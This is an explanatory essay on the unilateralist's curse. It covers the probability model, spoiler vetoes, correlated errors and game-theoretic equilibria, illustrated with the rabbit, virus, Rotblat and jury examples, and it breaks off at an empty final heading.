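# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Legitimacy of Small Groups Acting for Humanity

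## One actor, consequences for everyone

The unilateralist's curse is a tendency towards too much action when several people can each take a step that affects everyone and each decides alone. Even if all of them mean well, someone will take the step too often, because one person who overrates its value is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave a full account of this tendency in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. To counter it, they proposed the principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less ready to act alone. The argument bears on decisions about altering the climate, publishing dangerous biology and releasing AI systems. It also raises the question of who, if anyone, has the right to make such decisions for the rest of humanity.

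### A virus and some rabbits

Bostrom and his co-authors begin with an invented case. A group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody in the story is greedy or malicious, and the scientist who talks may have thought as hard as the others did. But his colleagues' judgement doesn't affect the outcome, because any one of them can reveal the secret.

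Another of their cases is that of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the colony of Victoria, who in 1859 asked his family in England to send him rabbits for hunting and released them on his estate, Barwon Park. Thirteen rabbits seem to have been sent and 24 arrived, probably because they bred before or during the voyage, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*. Austin supposedly remarked that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The wording may not be exact, since *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, cites only a 2007 magazine article for it. By 1865 Austin was telling a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his land. Their descendants advanced at about 100 kilometres a year until they had spread across almost the whole continent, and the National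 Museum of Australia puts the present cost at more than $200 million a year.

Others had brought rabbits to mainland Australia before Austin, though Bostrom and colleagues make it sound as if everyone else had held back when they write that many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, count more than 90 importations to the mainland before his, at least 30% of them reported as releases into the wild. Most of those animals were domestic breeds, and their populations died out or stayed local. Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Tasmania, Britain, France and domestic stock. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres, whose ancestry pointed to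 the part of England where Austin's family had caught his rabbits. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, had favoured several points of origin, with Barwon Park as a main one, and thought that quolls, small native predators, had wiped out most of the earlier releases. The genetic evidence counts against several origins for the main invasion, but it is compatible with quolls having wiped out earlier releases.

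Given these findings, the rabbit case shows fairly well that the more people are free to try something, the more likely it is that one attempt will be ruinous. Many settlers had tried to introduce rabbits, and Austin's attempt succeeded. The case is a weaker example of careful people disagreeing about the common good. Austin wanted game to shoot, other landowners imported rabbits for the same purpose, and some settlers praised him at the time. The landowners of Victoria might well have voted in his favour. The virus case is a better example of such disagreement, because the colleagues have considered publication and most oppose it, but their opposition makes no difference.

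### The basic terms

The *initiative* is the step someone might take, such as talking at the conference or letting the rabbits out. In a *unilateralist situation*, any single member of a group can take or block an initiative that affects others, whatever the rest think. The definition includes blocking because some initiatives need everyone's agreement. For example, if a treaty takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it, a single refusal stops it. The stakes can be trivial, as in one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where a player tells the coach about the surprise party that the rest of the team wanted to keep secret.

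In the basic version of the argument, every member of the group cares only about the *common good*, a term Bostrom and colleagues deliberately leave loose. In a note to the working paper, they say that the common good depends in part on the wellbeing of all persons and of any other individuals who matter morally. They take no position on how to combine one person's wellbeing with another's, and they allow that its distribution may count and that some things may have value apart from anyone's wellbeing. This loose definition is enough because the argument requires only that the initiative make things better or worse overall, that its value be the same whoever carries it out, and that people be able to misjudge that value in either direction.

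A *naive actor* acts whenever their own estimate of the initiative's value is positive, without considering what the others' restraint implies. Even a leading virologist is naive in this sense if she goes ahead on her own estimate without considering why five equally well-read colleagues have not.

If everyone in a unilateralist situation is a naive actor, the most optimistic of them decides for all. When the initiative is bad, that person is also the one who has overrated it most. Adding more people, each as careful as the first, makes it more likely that a bad initiative goes ahead, as a simple probability model confirms. Even if nobody is biased towards action and the group's errors are evenly balanced between too hopeful and too gloomy, the group will still act too often, because one person who is too hopeful is enough to change things for everyone.

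### The winner's curse

The pattern is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions, the tendency of the highest bidder to have overestimated what the item is worth. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the term goes back to a 1971 article by three oil-company employees, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, about bidding for drilling leases. No company knows how much oil lies under a tract, so each makes an estimate, and the lease tends to go to the company with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much.

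Auctioning a jar of coins is enough to produce the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) recommended that teachers auction one to their class to pay for lunch. Bazerman and Samuelson's *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983) reports on auctions of this kind with MBA students in twelve classes at Boston University. The jars held coins or paper clips, and each jar was worth $8.00, which the students did not know. According to Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015), the average estimate was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winner lost about two dollars on average.

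The students undervalued the jars by nearly three dollars on average, but the winners still overpaid. The highest bidder wins an auction, so the price depends on that person's error and not on the group's average estimate. A unilateralist situation works the same way. The dissenting scientist is like the highest bidder, and his colleagues' doubts, like the lower bids, don't affect the result.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse differ in people's aims. A bidder wants the item if it is worth the price to her, while the actor in a unilateralist situation wants to do what is best for everyone. The curses also differ in who bears the loss. The student who overbids loses a couple of dollars of her own, and an oil company that overpays year after year can find this out from its accounts and bid less. When the scientist is wrong about the virus,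 the loss falls largely on people who have never heard of him, and he may have no chance to learn from the mistake and do better.

### Where the argument came from

The 2013 version was a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The revised version appeared in the journal *Social Epistemology* in January 2016. Bostrom and colleagues added examples to it, including gene drives, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. They also removed a section called "Empowering powerful groups", which had raised the worry that a norm of going along with one's peers would help already powerful groups hold together. Their example was a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses can destroy by walking out. The public is better off if each boss follows his own judgement. Some material from that section remains, but the published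 paper no longer treats the strengthening of powerful groups as a separate objection.

The argument appeals to people concerned with humanity's long-run future because their main worry is an irreversible mistake that affects everyone, including generations not yet born. The curse also affects reversible steps, but in a milder form, since the harm is then mostly wasted effort and whatever damage happens before anyone notices. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the curse's effects could be "particularly devastating" in matters of global significance, and they suggested building institutions that make unilateralist situations rarer. The argument also implies that keeping dangerous tools away from reckless or wicked people is not enough to prevent disasters, because a group made up entirely of conscientious people can cause one, and is more likely to as it gets larger.

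The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this kind of decision in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process and saw that a chain reaction could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so others could have released the same information. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Even so, Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

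Rotblat's initiative was to tell people something true, and an *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The airborne virus poses the same kind of risk, and Bostrom and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell outsiders what they would be voting on without releasing the information in dispute.

### Deciding well and having the right to decide

The curse is a claim that people will, under certain conditions, too often make the error of taking initiatives they would reject if they knew their true value. A remedy for it makes a good decision more likely. *Legitimacy*, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, is a separate question. Besides asking whether Rotblat, Austin or the scientist at the conference judged correctly, people can ask what entitled him to judge on everyone's behalf. Political philosophers hold rival theories about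 this.

In practice the two questions arise together. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the weapon, but argued that the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed this risk, because secrecy let a security elite determine nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They were both weighing risks against benefits and objecting to who made the decisions. Yet the magazine's staff were also a small group, and the public had no more say in their decision to publish than in the governments' decision to stay silent.

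A simpler example from Bostrom and colleagues helps to separate whether a group decides well from whether it has the right to decide. Three people are able to carry out an initiative, and two of them think it would be for the best. It would affect millions of others, almost all of whom think it would do more harm than good. The original example does not specify who is right, but suppose the two understand the matter better than the millions do, and the initiative turns out as well as they expected. The three have then decided well, but the millions can still complain that the decision was not theirs to make. They could have made this complaint before anyone knew the outcome, so a good outcome does not by itself answer it. Now suppose instead that the three let everyone affected decide, and the initiative is rejected. Many people would say that this larger group had a better claim to decide,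 even though, if the two were right about the initiative, it decided badly.

The two questions are especially easy to confuse in a vote, because people value voting both for pooling judgement and for giving everyone a say. Those purposes can call for a different *electorate*, meaning the people whose views count in a real or imagined vote on the initiative. There is a case for admitting only people competent to judge the initiative if the aim is accuracy, and for admitting everyone it will affect, competent or not, if the aim is to respect them. Bostrom and colleagues raise both possibilities, add an argument for excluding any party that would ignore the result, and leave the choice between them for further discussion.

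## Why well-meaning actors act too often

In a hypothetical case from Bostrom and colleagues, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree. A short probability model shows how likely such an outcome is when the initiative really is harmful.

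### The model

Any one of N actors can carry out the initiative. The initiative has a true value V, which is positive if it makes things better overall and negative if it makes them worse. V is the same whoever acts and however many act. Nobody knows V, so each actor forms an estimate, which equals V plus an error. The errors are independent, so one actor's error gives no information about anyone else's. The actors are all naive, meaning that each goes ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero.

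Let F(x) be the probability that an actor's error is no larger than x. If a harmful initiative has a value of −1, an actor goes ahead only when their error is greater than 1, because a smaller error leaves the estimate at or below zero. For any harmful initiative, the error has to be greater than −V. The rest follows in three steps:

- One actor holds back with probability F(−V).
- Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V)^N.
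- In every other case at least one of them acts, so the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N.

To get numbers from the formula, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the errors then lie between −1 and 1. With V = −1, the probability that a single actor's error is small enough for them to hold back is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the probability that all hold back is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so the initiative goes ahead 49.9% of the time. With five, it goes ahead 58% of the time. The chance therefore first passes 50% at five actors, not at four as Bostrom and colleagues write.

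The table applies the same formula to other cases. Its percentages were calculated for this report, except for the figures just given for V = −1.

| Number of actors | Mildly harmful (V = −0.5) | Harmful (V = −1) | Very harmful (V = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

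With twenty actors, as in the climate case, an initiative with a value of −1 is almost certain to go ahead. The chance keeps rising towards 100% as the group grows, however harmful the initiative is. Bostrom and colleagues give one exception in the notes to their working paper, which is that if errors have a maximum size and the initiative's harm exceeds that maximum, nobody will make a big enough mistake to go ahead.

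In the formula, the initiative's harm matters only relative to the usual size of the errors. If the spread of the errors doubles, an initiative with a value of −1 goes ahead as often as one with a value of −0.5 did before, so for five actors the chance rises from 58% to 84%. This fits Armstrong's (2016) point about tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm, in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Because such disasters are rare, there is little data on them, and people have to rely on theoretical models. Different actors then reach very different conclusions, which strengthens the curse. The low figures in the last column of the table are therefore no reassurance about catastrophes. They are low because the harm is large compared with the errors, and with catastrophes the errors may be just as large.

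### Neither selfishness nor bias

All the actors in the model want the same thing and disagree only about whether the initiative would achieve it. Selfish people can also harm others by acting alone, but for different reasons. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the initiative may be good for them and bad for everyone else, or they may overestimate what they will gain.

The curse arises in the model even though the actors are unbiased, with errors as likely to be too low as too high. If people tend to be too optimistic, harmful initiatives go ahead even more often, but this would also be true of a single person deciding alone. Pessimism can partly cancel the curse. If all five actors underrate every initiative by half a unit, an initiative with a value of −1 goes ahead 29% of the time, which is still nearly twice the rate for one unbiased actor. The five would have to underrate everything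 by about 0.83 units to match that actor's rate of 16%. Bostrom and colleagues accept that pessimism and the curse might balance in some cases but think this may be rare.

The model's result depends on the actors being naive, meaning that they don't consider what the others' restraint implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows that the result changes when they do. Whether the model describes real people therefore depends partly on how they behave when others can act too. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. The participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an event would further it, and any one of them could make the event happen. They often went ahead when their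 own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

Lewis and colleagues also found an opposite tendency. People disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and they sometimes declined to act even when acting seemed desirable. People still usually acted too often, but fear of responsibility reduced this when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The professionals responded to scenarios and the laypeople played economic games, so the experiments are better evidence of how people reason than of how often they would release a virus. Still, the results suggest that the naive actor is a fair first approximation, but least accurate for small groups facing grave decisions.

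### The highest estimate and the average

It may seem odd that adding careful people makes a group's decisions worse, because a well-known theorem reaches the opposite conclusion. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his *jury theorem* in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

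The five actors in the model meet these conditions. Each correctly judges an initiative worth −1 84% of the time. If they decide by majority vote, they wrongly approve it only about 3% of the time, but if any one of them can act alone, it goes ahead 58% of the time. The people and their errors are the same in both cases, but in a vote the others usually outnumber a single badly mistaken person who could otherwise go ahead alone.

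Bostrom and colleagues explain the contrast in terms of estimates. The highest estimate, like the highest bid in an auction, tends to be too high even when the average is close to the true value, and the gap grows with the number of people. (Condorcet's theorem is about votes, not average estimates, but the same reasoning applies to averages when the errors are balanced.) With five actors and a true value of −1, the average of their estimates is above zero only about 1% of the time, but the highest is typically about 0.16, which is enough to make someone act. With twenty actors, the highest is typically about 0.87, so a harmful initiative looks clearly beneficial to the person who decides whether it happens.

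The theorem concerns only how well a group decides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't address whether a decision is democratically legitimate, so the 3% figure gives outsiders no reason to accept the authority of the five.

### The spoiler case

In a *spoiler case*, any one member of a group can block an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr has to stay in the underworld.

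The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. Suppose five people each hold a veto over an initiative with a value of +1. Each wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, so at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. The most pessimistic member decides for everyone, and the group loses good initiatives instead of carrying out bad ones. As more people hold a veto, it becomes almost certain that at least one will block even a good proposal.

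Bostrom and colleagues' main real-world example is the United Nations Security Council. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. In 2011, the United States defended its veto of a draft condemning Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would hinder peace talks.

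That defence appeals to the common good, but Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests. The Council is therefore a clear example of a rule that lets one member block the rest, but a less certain example of well-meaning members making honest mistakes. A member that vetoes a resolution because it harms an ally may have judged the common good accurately.

*The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, another LessWrong post, applies the spoiler case to censorship. A forum member who publishes something the others think harmful is acting alone, but so is a member of a review board who vetoes a post that the rest of the board would publish. People who cite the curse as a reason for caution can therefore recreate it by giving everyone a veto. A comment under the post adds that a veto may not prevent the action. When a member of the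 UN Security Council blocks a measure, a group of countries can often go ahead outside the UN, so the veto makes the UN less effective without necessarily stopping the measure.

### Whether acting too often makes things worse

The figures for a harmful initiative leave out the benefit of having several people who can act. If an initiative is worth +1, a single decider wrongly rejects it 16% of the time. With five naive actors, the group misses it only if all five wrongly reject it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Bostrom and colleagues mention that good initiatives pose no problem, since somebody is very likely to carry them out, but they don't calculate how many good initiatives would make up for the bad ones.

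The comparison that follows is this text's own calculation. Suppose that every initiative is worth either +1 or −1, and that a share g of them are good. The single decider has the same errors as each of the five and follows the same rule, acting whenever the estimate is positive. The average result per initiative is then:

- for five naive actors: 0.9999 × g − 0.578 × (1 − g)
- for a single decider: 0.841 × g − 0.159 × (1 − g)

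The five naive actors do better than the single decider when g, the share of initiatives that are good, is above about 0.73, and worse when it is below.

If half of a hundred initiatives are good, the five carry out all 50 good ones and about 29 bad ones, for a net gain of 21. The single decider carries out 42 good ones and 8 bad ones, for a net gain of 34. If 80 are good, the five carry out all 80 and about 12 bad ones, for a net gain of 68, while the single decider gains only 64 because they miss 13 good ones. If fewer than about 37% are good, five naive actors do more harm than good overall, so it would be better if nobody acted.

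The comparison is slightly unfair to the single decider, because someone who knew that most initiatives were good would sensibly go ahead with some that looked mildly harmful. If the single decider made the best possible use of this knowledge, the five would do better only when more than about 82% of initiatives are good. They can still do better because together they have more information than one person, even though they use it badly.

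"Acting too often" can therefore mean two things. In the model, the five almost always carry out more initiatives than they would if they knew the true values. This is the sense in which Bostrom and colleagues use the phrase, and it holds for practically any mixture of good and bad initiatives. It doesn't follow that the world would be better off with a single decider, who carries out too few initiatives when most are good. (For vetoes the condition is reversed. Five people who can each block an initiative do better than a single decider only if fewer than about 27% of proposals are good.)

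The distinction matters for an objection in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong. The post argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs in most areas of life. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also argues that many pressures already discourage acting alone, such as the urge to conform, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters.

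Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that the curse may have been a net benefit to humanity. They consider this compatible with their argument, because other pressures may have made people far too reluctant to act, and the curse may have brought them closer to acting as often as they should. The model gives this reply some support, since strong enough pessimism offsets the curse. But if the reply is right, removing the curse could do harm wherever those other pressures remain.

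The historical examples don't show what share of initiatives are good. A list of famous mavericks leaves out people who were just as confident but wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember because they were more extreme, even if they were less frequent. The share probably also differs between fields. Even if it is well above 73% for new scientific theories, this is little help in deciding whether to publish instructions for making a virus.

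### When the assumptions fail

Errors are independent in the model, but they rarely are in practice. Two experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of voting lists several reasons, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. These usually make errors positively correlated, so if one person is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

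Correlation of this kind weakens the curse. Suppose the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means everyone makes the same error. With five actors, an initiative with a value of −1 then goes ahead 41% of the time instead of 58%, about as often as with three independent actors. With twenty actors, the chance is 65% instead of 97%. If the correlation is perfect, the chance stays at 16% however many actors there are, because they all make the same decision. Correlation of 0.5 also lowers the share of initiatives that must be good for five actors to do better than a single decider, from 73% to 64%.

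However, correlation also makes voting less reliable. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority of the five wrongly approves the initiative 11% of the time instead of 3%. These are averages, and a particular case can be much worse. If all five rely on the same flawed study, which makes the initiative look a full unit better than it is, each is as likely to approve it as not. There is then a 97% chance that at least one goes ahead, and a 50% chance that a majority approves. In a comment on *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, its author treats systematic bias across a whole community as a different and harder problem, since listening to one's peers doesn't correct it.

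The number of actors is also often uncertain. Rotblat could only guess that other physicists were doing similar experiments. If someone counts five possible actors and there are really ten, the chance that an initiative with a value of −1 goes ahead is 82%, not 58%. Repeated decisions have a similar effect. If five actors each consider the initiative four times, with fresh and independent errors each time, there are effectively twenty chances for someone to get it wrong. Using the average number of actors can also be misleading. If there are equally likely to be one or nine actors, the chance is 47%, lower than the 58% for the average of five. This uncertainty also makes it hard for actors to correct for the curse, because the right amount of caution depends on how many others there are.

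Counting everyone with the means to act can also overestimate the number of naive actors. Armstrong points out that most cities could probably afford to release sulphates, so counting them all would make it almost certain that one would go ahead. Yet he thinks it very unlikely that a city would start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries usually settle matters like this through long negotiations, in which they share information and their estimates of the benefits. A city that expects to be bound by such negotiations shouldn't be counted as a naive actor.

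How much harm a mistake does depends on whether someone can undo it. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on to the next stage, because many later tests are designed to find such dangers. An overoptimistic decision at this point wastes some time and money but is unlikely to hurt patients. Undoing mistakes can also be expensive, though. Bostrom and colleagues mention that actors could end up in a tug-of-war, with some repeatedly reversing what others have done.

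In the comparison between five naive actors and a single decider, the five do better as long as more than 73% of initiatives are good. With the same chances of misjudgement, that threshold falls to about 40% if people notice a bad initiative early and reverse it, so that it does only a quarter of the harm. It rises to about 96% if bad initiatives are irreversible and do ten times as much harm as good ones do good.

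Holding back can also be reversible. A scientist who keeps a result secret this year can publish it next year, but nobody can make a published result secret again. If waiting loses only a quarter of a good initiative's value, because someone carries it out later, and bad initiatives still do their full harm, the five need more than about 91% of initiatives to be good.

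## What changes when actors reason about each other

A naive actor considers only their own estimate and ignores the evidence in everyone else's restraint. An actor can take that evidence into account without speaking to anyone, as careful bidders do at auctions. A bidder pays only if she wins, so she estimates what the item is worth if her bid is the highest, and she bids less than her first estimate, which economists call *bid shading*.

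Bostrom and colleagues describe an equivalent for unilateralist situations. The actor evaluates the initiative assuming that their own estimate is the highest in the group and that everyone else opposes it. In a spoiler case, the actor assumes instead that their estimate is the lowest and that everyone else is in favour. The others might well agree with the actor, but if one of them is going to act anyway, the actor's choice makes no difference. The actor should therefore plan for the case where they are *decisive*, meaning that nobody else will act.

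### How cautious to be

To find out how much caution this requires, Bostrom and colleagues suppose that all actors use the same threshold and go ahead only if their estimate is above it. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of all initiatives are good. Errors follow the same curve as in the naive model. A single actor should then go ahead on any estimate above 0. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

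Suppose that one of four actors has an estimate of 1. Because extreme values are rare in this model and errors are as large as the values themselves, her best guess from that estimate alone is that the initiative is worth 0.5. She then supposes that the other three all have estimates below 1, which lowers her best guess to 0 and gives her no reason either to act or to hold back. If her estimate were any higher, she should act.

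Four naive actors carry out an initiative worth −1 about half the time. Four cautious actors, who use a threshold of 1, do so only 9% of the time. But they miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, while naive actors almost never miss one. A single actor makes each of these mistakes 16% of the time, so four cautious actors do better than one on both. Over the whole range of initiatives, half of which are good, four naive actors go ahead in 80% of cases and four cautious actors in about 51%, so the right threshold removes almost all of the bias in this model.

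It does so only if the actors know how the true values and the errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, how many other actors there are, and that the others are using the same threshold. If all four actors believe that there are only two of them and use a threshold of 0.54, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead rises from 9% to 23%. Bostrom and colleagues add that people have limited ability to calculate and that the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number. They conclude that the method may typically be infeasible.

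The actors would at least have no motive to break the rule. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers actors who want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they can all share is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning none of them can improve the expected result by changing strategy alone. The four actors therefore need nobody to police the threshold, though they would still have difficulty working out what it should be.

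### Aumann's theorem

Actors who can talk might hope to settle their disagreement instead of guessing at each other's estimates. A theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976 suggests that they should succeed. It applies to people who start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and who correctly revise it into a *posterior* as evidence comes in. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that if these people's posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge, their posteriors must be identical, even if they have seen different evidence.

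If actors met these conditions, they would all favour the initiative or all oppose it, and adding more actors would not make a harmful initiative more likely. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem is much help in practice, mainly because it requires identical priors. Two virologists may have disagreed about how often terrorists succeed in using published research before either saw the paper in question, and the theorem does not imply that they would then come to agree.

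The actors also have to make their honest posteriors common knowledge, which can be as hard as sharing the data. Communication takes time and money, and the actors may not know who the others are. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile even when everyone has the relevant facts and has discussed them at length.

### Publishing a paper as a jury verdict

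*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines what rational actors would do if they couldn't communicate. It borrows a model from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Because any juror can prevent a conviction, a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, the defendant is probably guilty, so a juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent may still vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule, which seems to protect the innocent, can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones. They also showed that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

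Scientists with a potentially dangerous paper are in the same position as the jury. Any one of them can publish it, just as any one juror can acquit, and staying silent is like voting to convict. In the post's model, the paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each scientist receives a *signal*, a private impression that is either favourable or unfavourable. The signals are independent and equally accurate, and the scientists all want the same outcome. They decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choices.

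Suppose 15 scientists each receive a signal about whether a paper is beneficial or harmful, and each signal is right 75% of the time. They regard publishing a harmful paper and withholding a beneficial one as equally bad, so each wants the paper published if it is more than 50% likely to be beneficial. If they all follow their signals, the choice of a scientist with a favourable signal matters only when the other 14 stay silent, which happens only when all their signals are unfavourable. Her signal cancels out one of theirs, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds that the paper is harmful, bringing them to about 1.6 million to one. She should therefore stay silent despite her favourable signal. This means that "act on your own signal" is not an equilibrium here, because anyone who expects the others to follow the rule has good reason to break it.

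Now suppose that all the scientists reason this way and nobody ever publishes. Their silence is then no evidence about their signals, because they would stay silent whatever those signals were. A scientist with a favourable signal therefore has only that signal as evidence. Given that signal, the paper is 75% likely to be beneficial, so she should publish, and "never act" is not an equilibrium either.

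Both conclusions depend on how confident the scientists need to be before publishing. If they required 80% confidence, a single favourable signal would not be enough, and never publishing would be an equilibrium. Following their own signals could be an equilibrium if the threshold were very low. In the post's example, three scientists have signals that are 60% accurate, and they are willing to publish if the paper is at least 10% likely to be beneficial. With one favourable signal and two unfavourable ones, the paper is 40% likely to be beneficial (the post gives 23%, but its own formula gives 40%), so a scientist with a favourable signal should publish even on the assumption that both colleagues disagree. Naive behaviour can therefore be rational when the possible benefit is large compared with the possible harm.

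### Fifteen scientists

Between always following a favourable signal and never following it, there is a *mixed strategy*, in which the scientists leave the decision partly to chance. Those with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals publish with some probability r. In equilibrium, a scientist with a favourable signal must have no preference between publishing and staying silent, since otherwise she would not leave the choice to chance. The value of r follows from this condition:

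- If the paper is beneficial, each scientist has a 75% chance of a favourable signal, so each stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75r.
- If the paper is harmful, each has only a 25% chance of a favourable signal, so each stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25r.
- A favourable signal makes it three times as likely that the paper is beneficial. The silence of the other 14 must exactly cancel this, so ((1 − 0.25r) / (1 − 0.75r))^14 = 3.

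The solution is r = 0.145, so a scientist with a favourable signal publishes about 15% of the time. If the paper is harmful, each of the 15 scientists stays silent with probability 0.964. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.964 to the fifteenth power, or about 57%, so there is a 43% chance that somebody publishes. If the paper is beneficial, each stays silent with probability 0.891, and there is an 18% chance that nobody publishes and the benefit is lost.

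The table compares this result with other ways in which the same 15 people could decide.

| How the 15 decide | Harmful paper published | Beneficial paper withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion |
| Each allows for the others (mixed strategy) | 43% | 18% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Reasoning about each other more than halves the 15 scientists' risk of publishing a harmful paper. But they still make the wrong decision about 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for one scientist deciding alone. In the threshold model, four cautious actors did better than one because each could wait for an unusually high estimate. The scientists can't do this because every favourable signal is equally strong, so they can be cautious only by ignoring some of their favourable signals at random.

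In his 2012 paper, Armstrong mentions that actors might do better if someone could assign them different roles. The third row of the table is an example. He also shows that an equilibrium that relies on chance is weak. If 14 scientists keep to the 15% rule, the fifteenth can publish on every favourable signal, or never publish, without changing the expected result, so she gains nothing by either keeping to the rule or abandoning it. If all 15 published on every favourable signal, they would get the result in the first row.

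When the scientists use the mixed strategy, the chance of publishing a harmful paper stays at about 42% and the chance of withholding a beneficial one at about 19%, however large the group becomes. If they were naive, the chance of publication would approach 100% as the group grew. The accuracy of the signals and the confidence the scientists require before publishing matter much more than their number. If the signals are 90% accurate, the 15 scientists publish a harmful paper 24% of the time and withhold a beneficial one 7% of the time. If the signals are 75% accurate but the scientists want to be 70% sure before publishing, they publish a harmful paper 12% of the time and withhold a beneficial one 67% of the time.

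The majority vote does much better because it uses all 15 signals, while the scientists in the mixed strategy can only guess at what the others have seen. Taking turns would not solve this problem. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another. Discussion can help more. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the jury model and finds conditions under which jurors can vote as their evidence suggests. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer mistakes than any other voting rule. The scientists' poor results therefore come partly from the assumption that they can't share their evidence.

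### Evidence from juries

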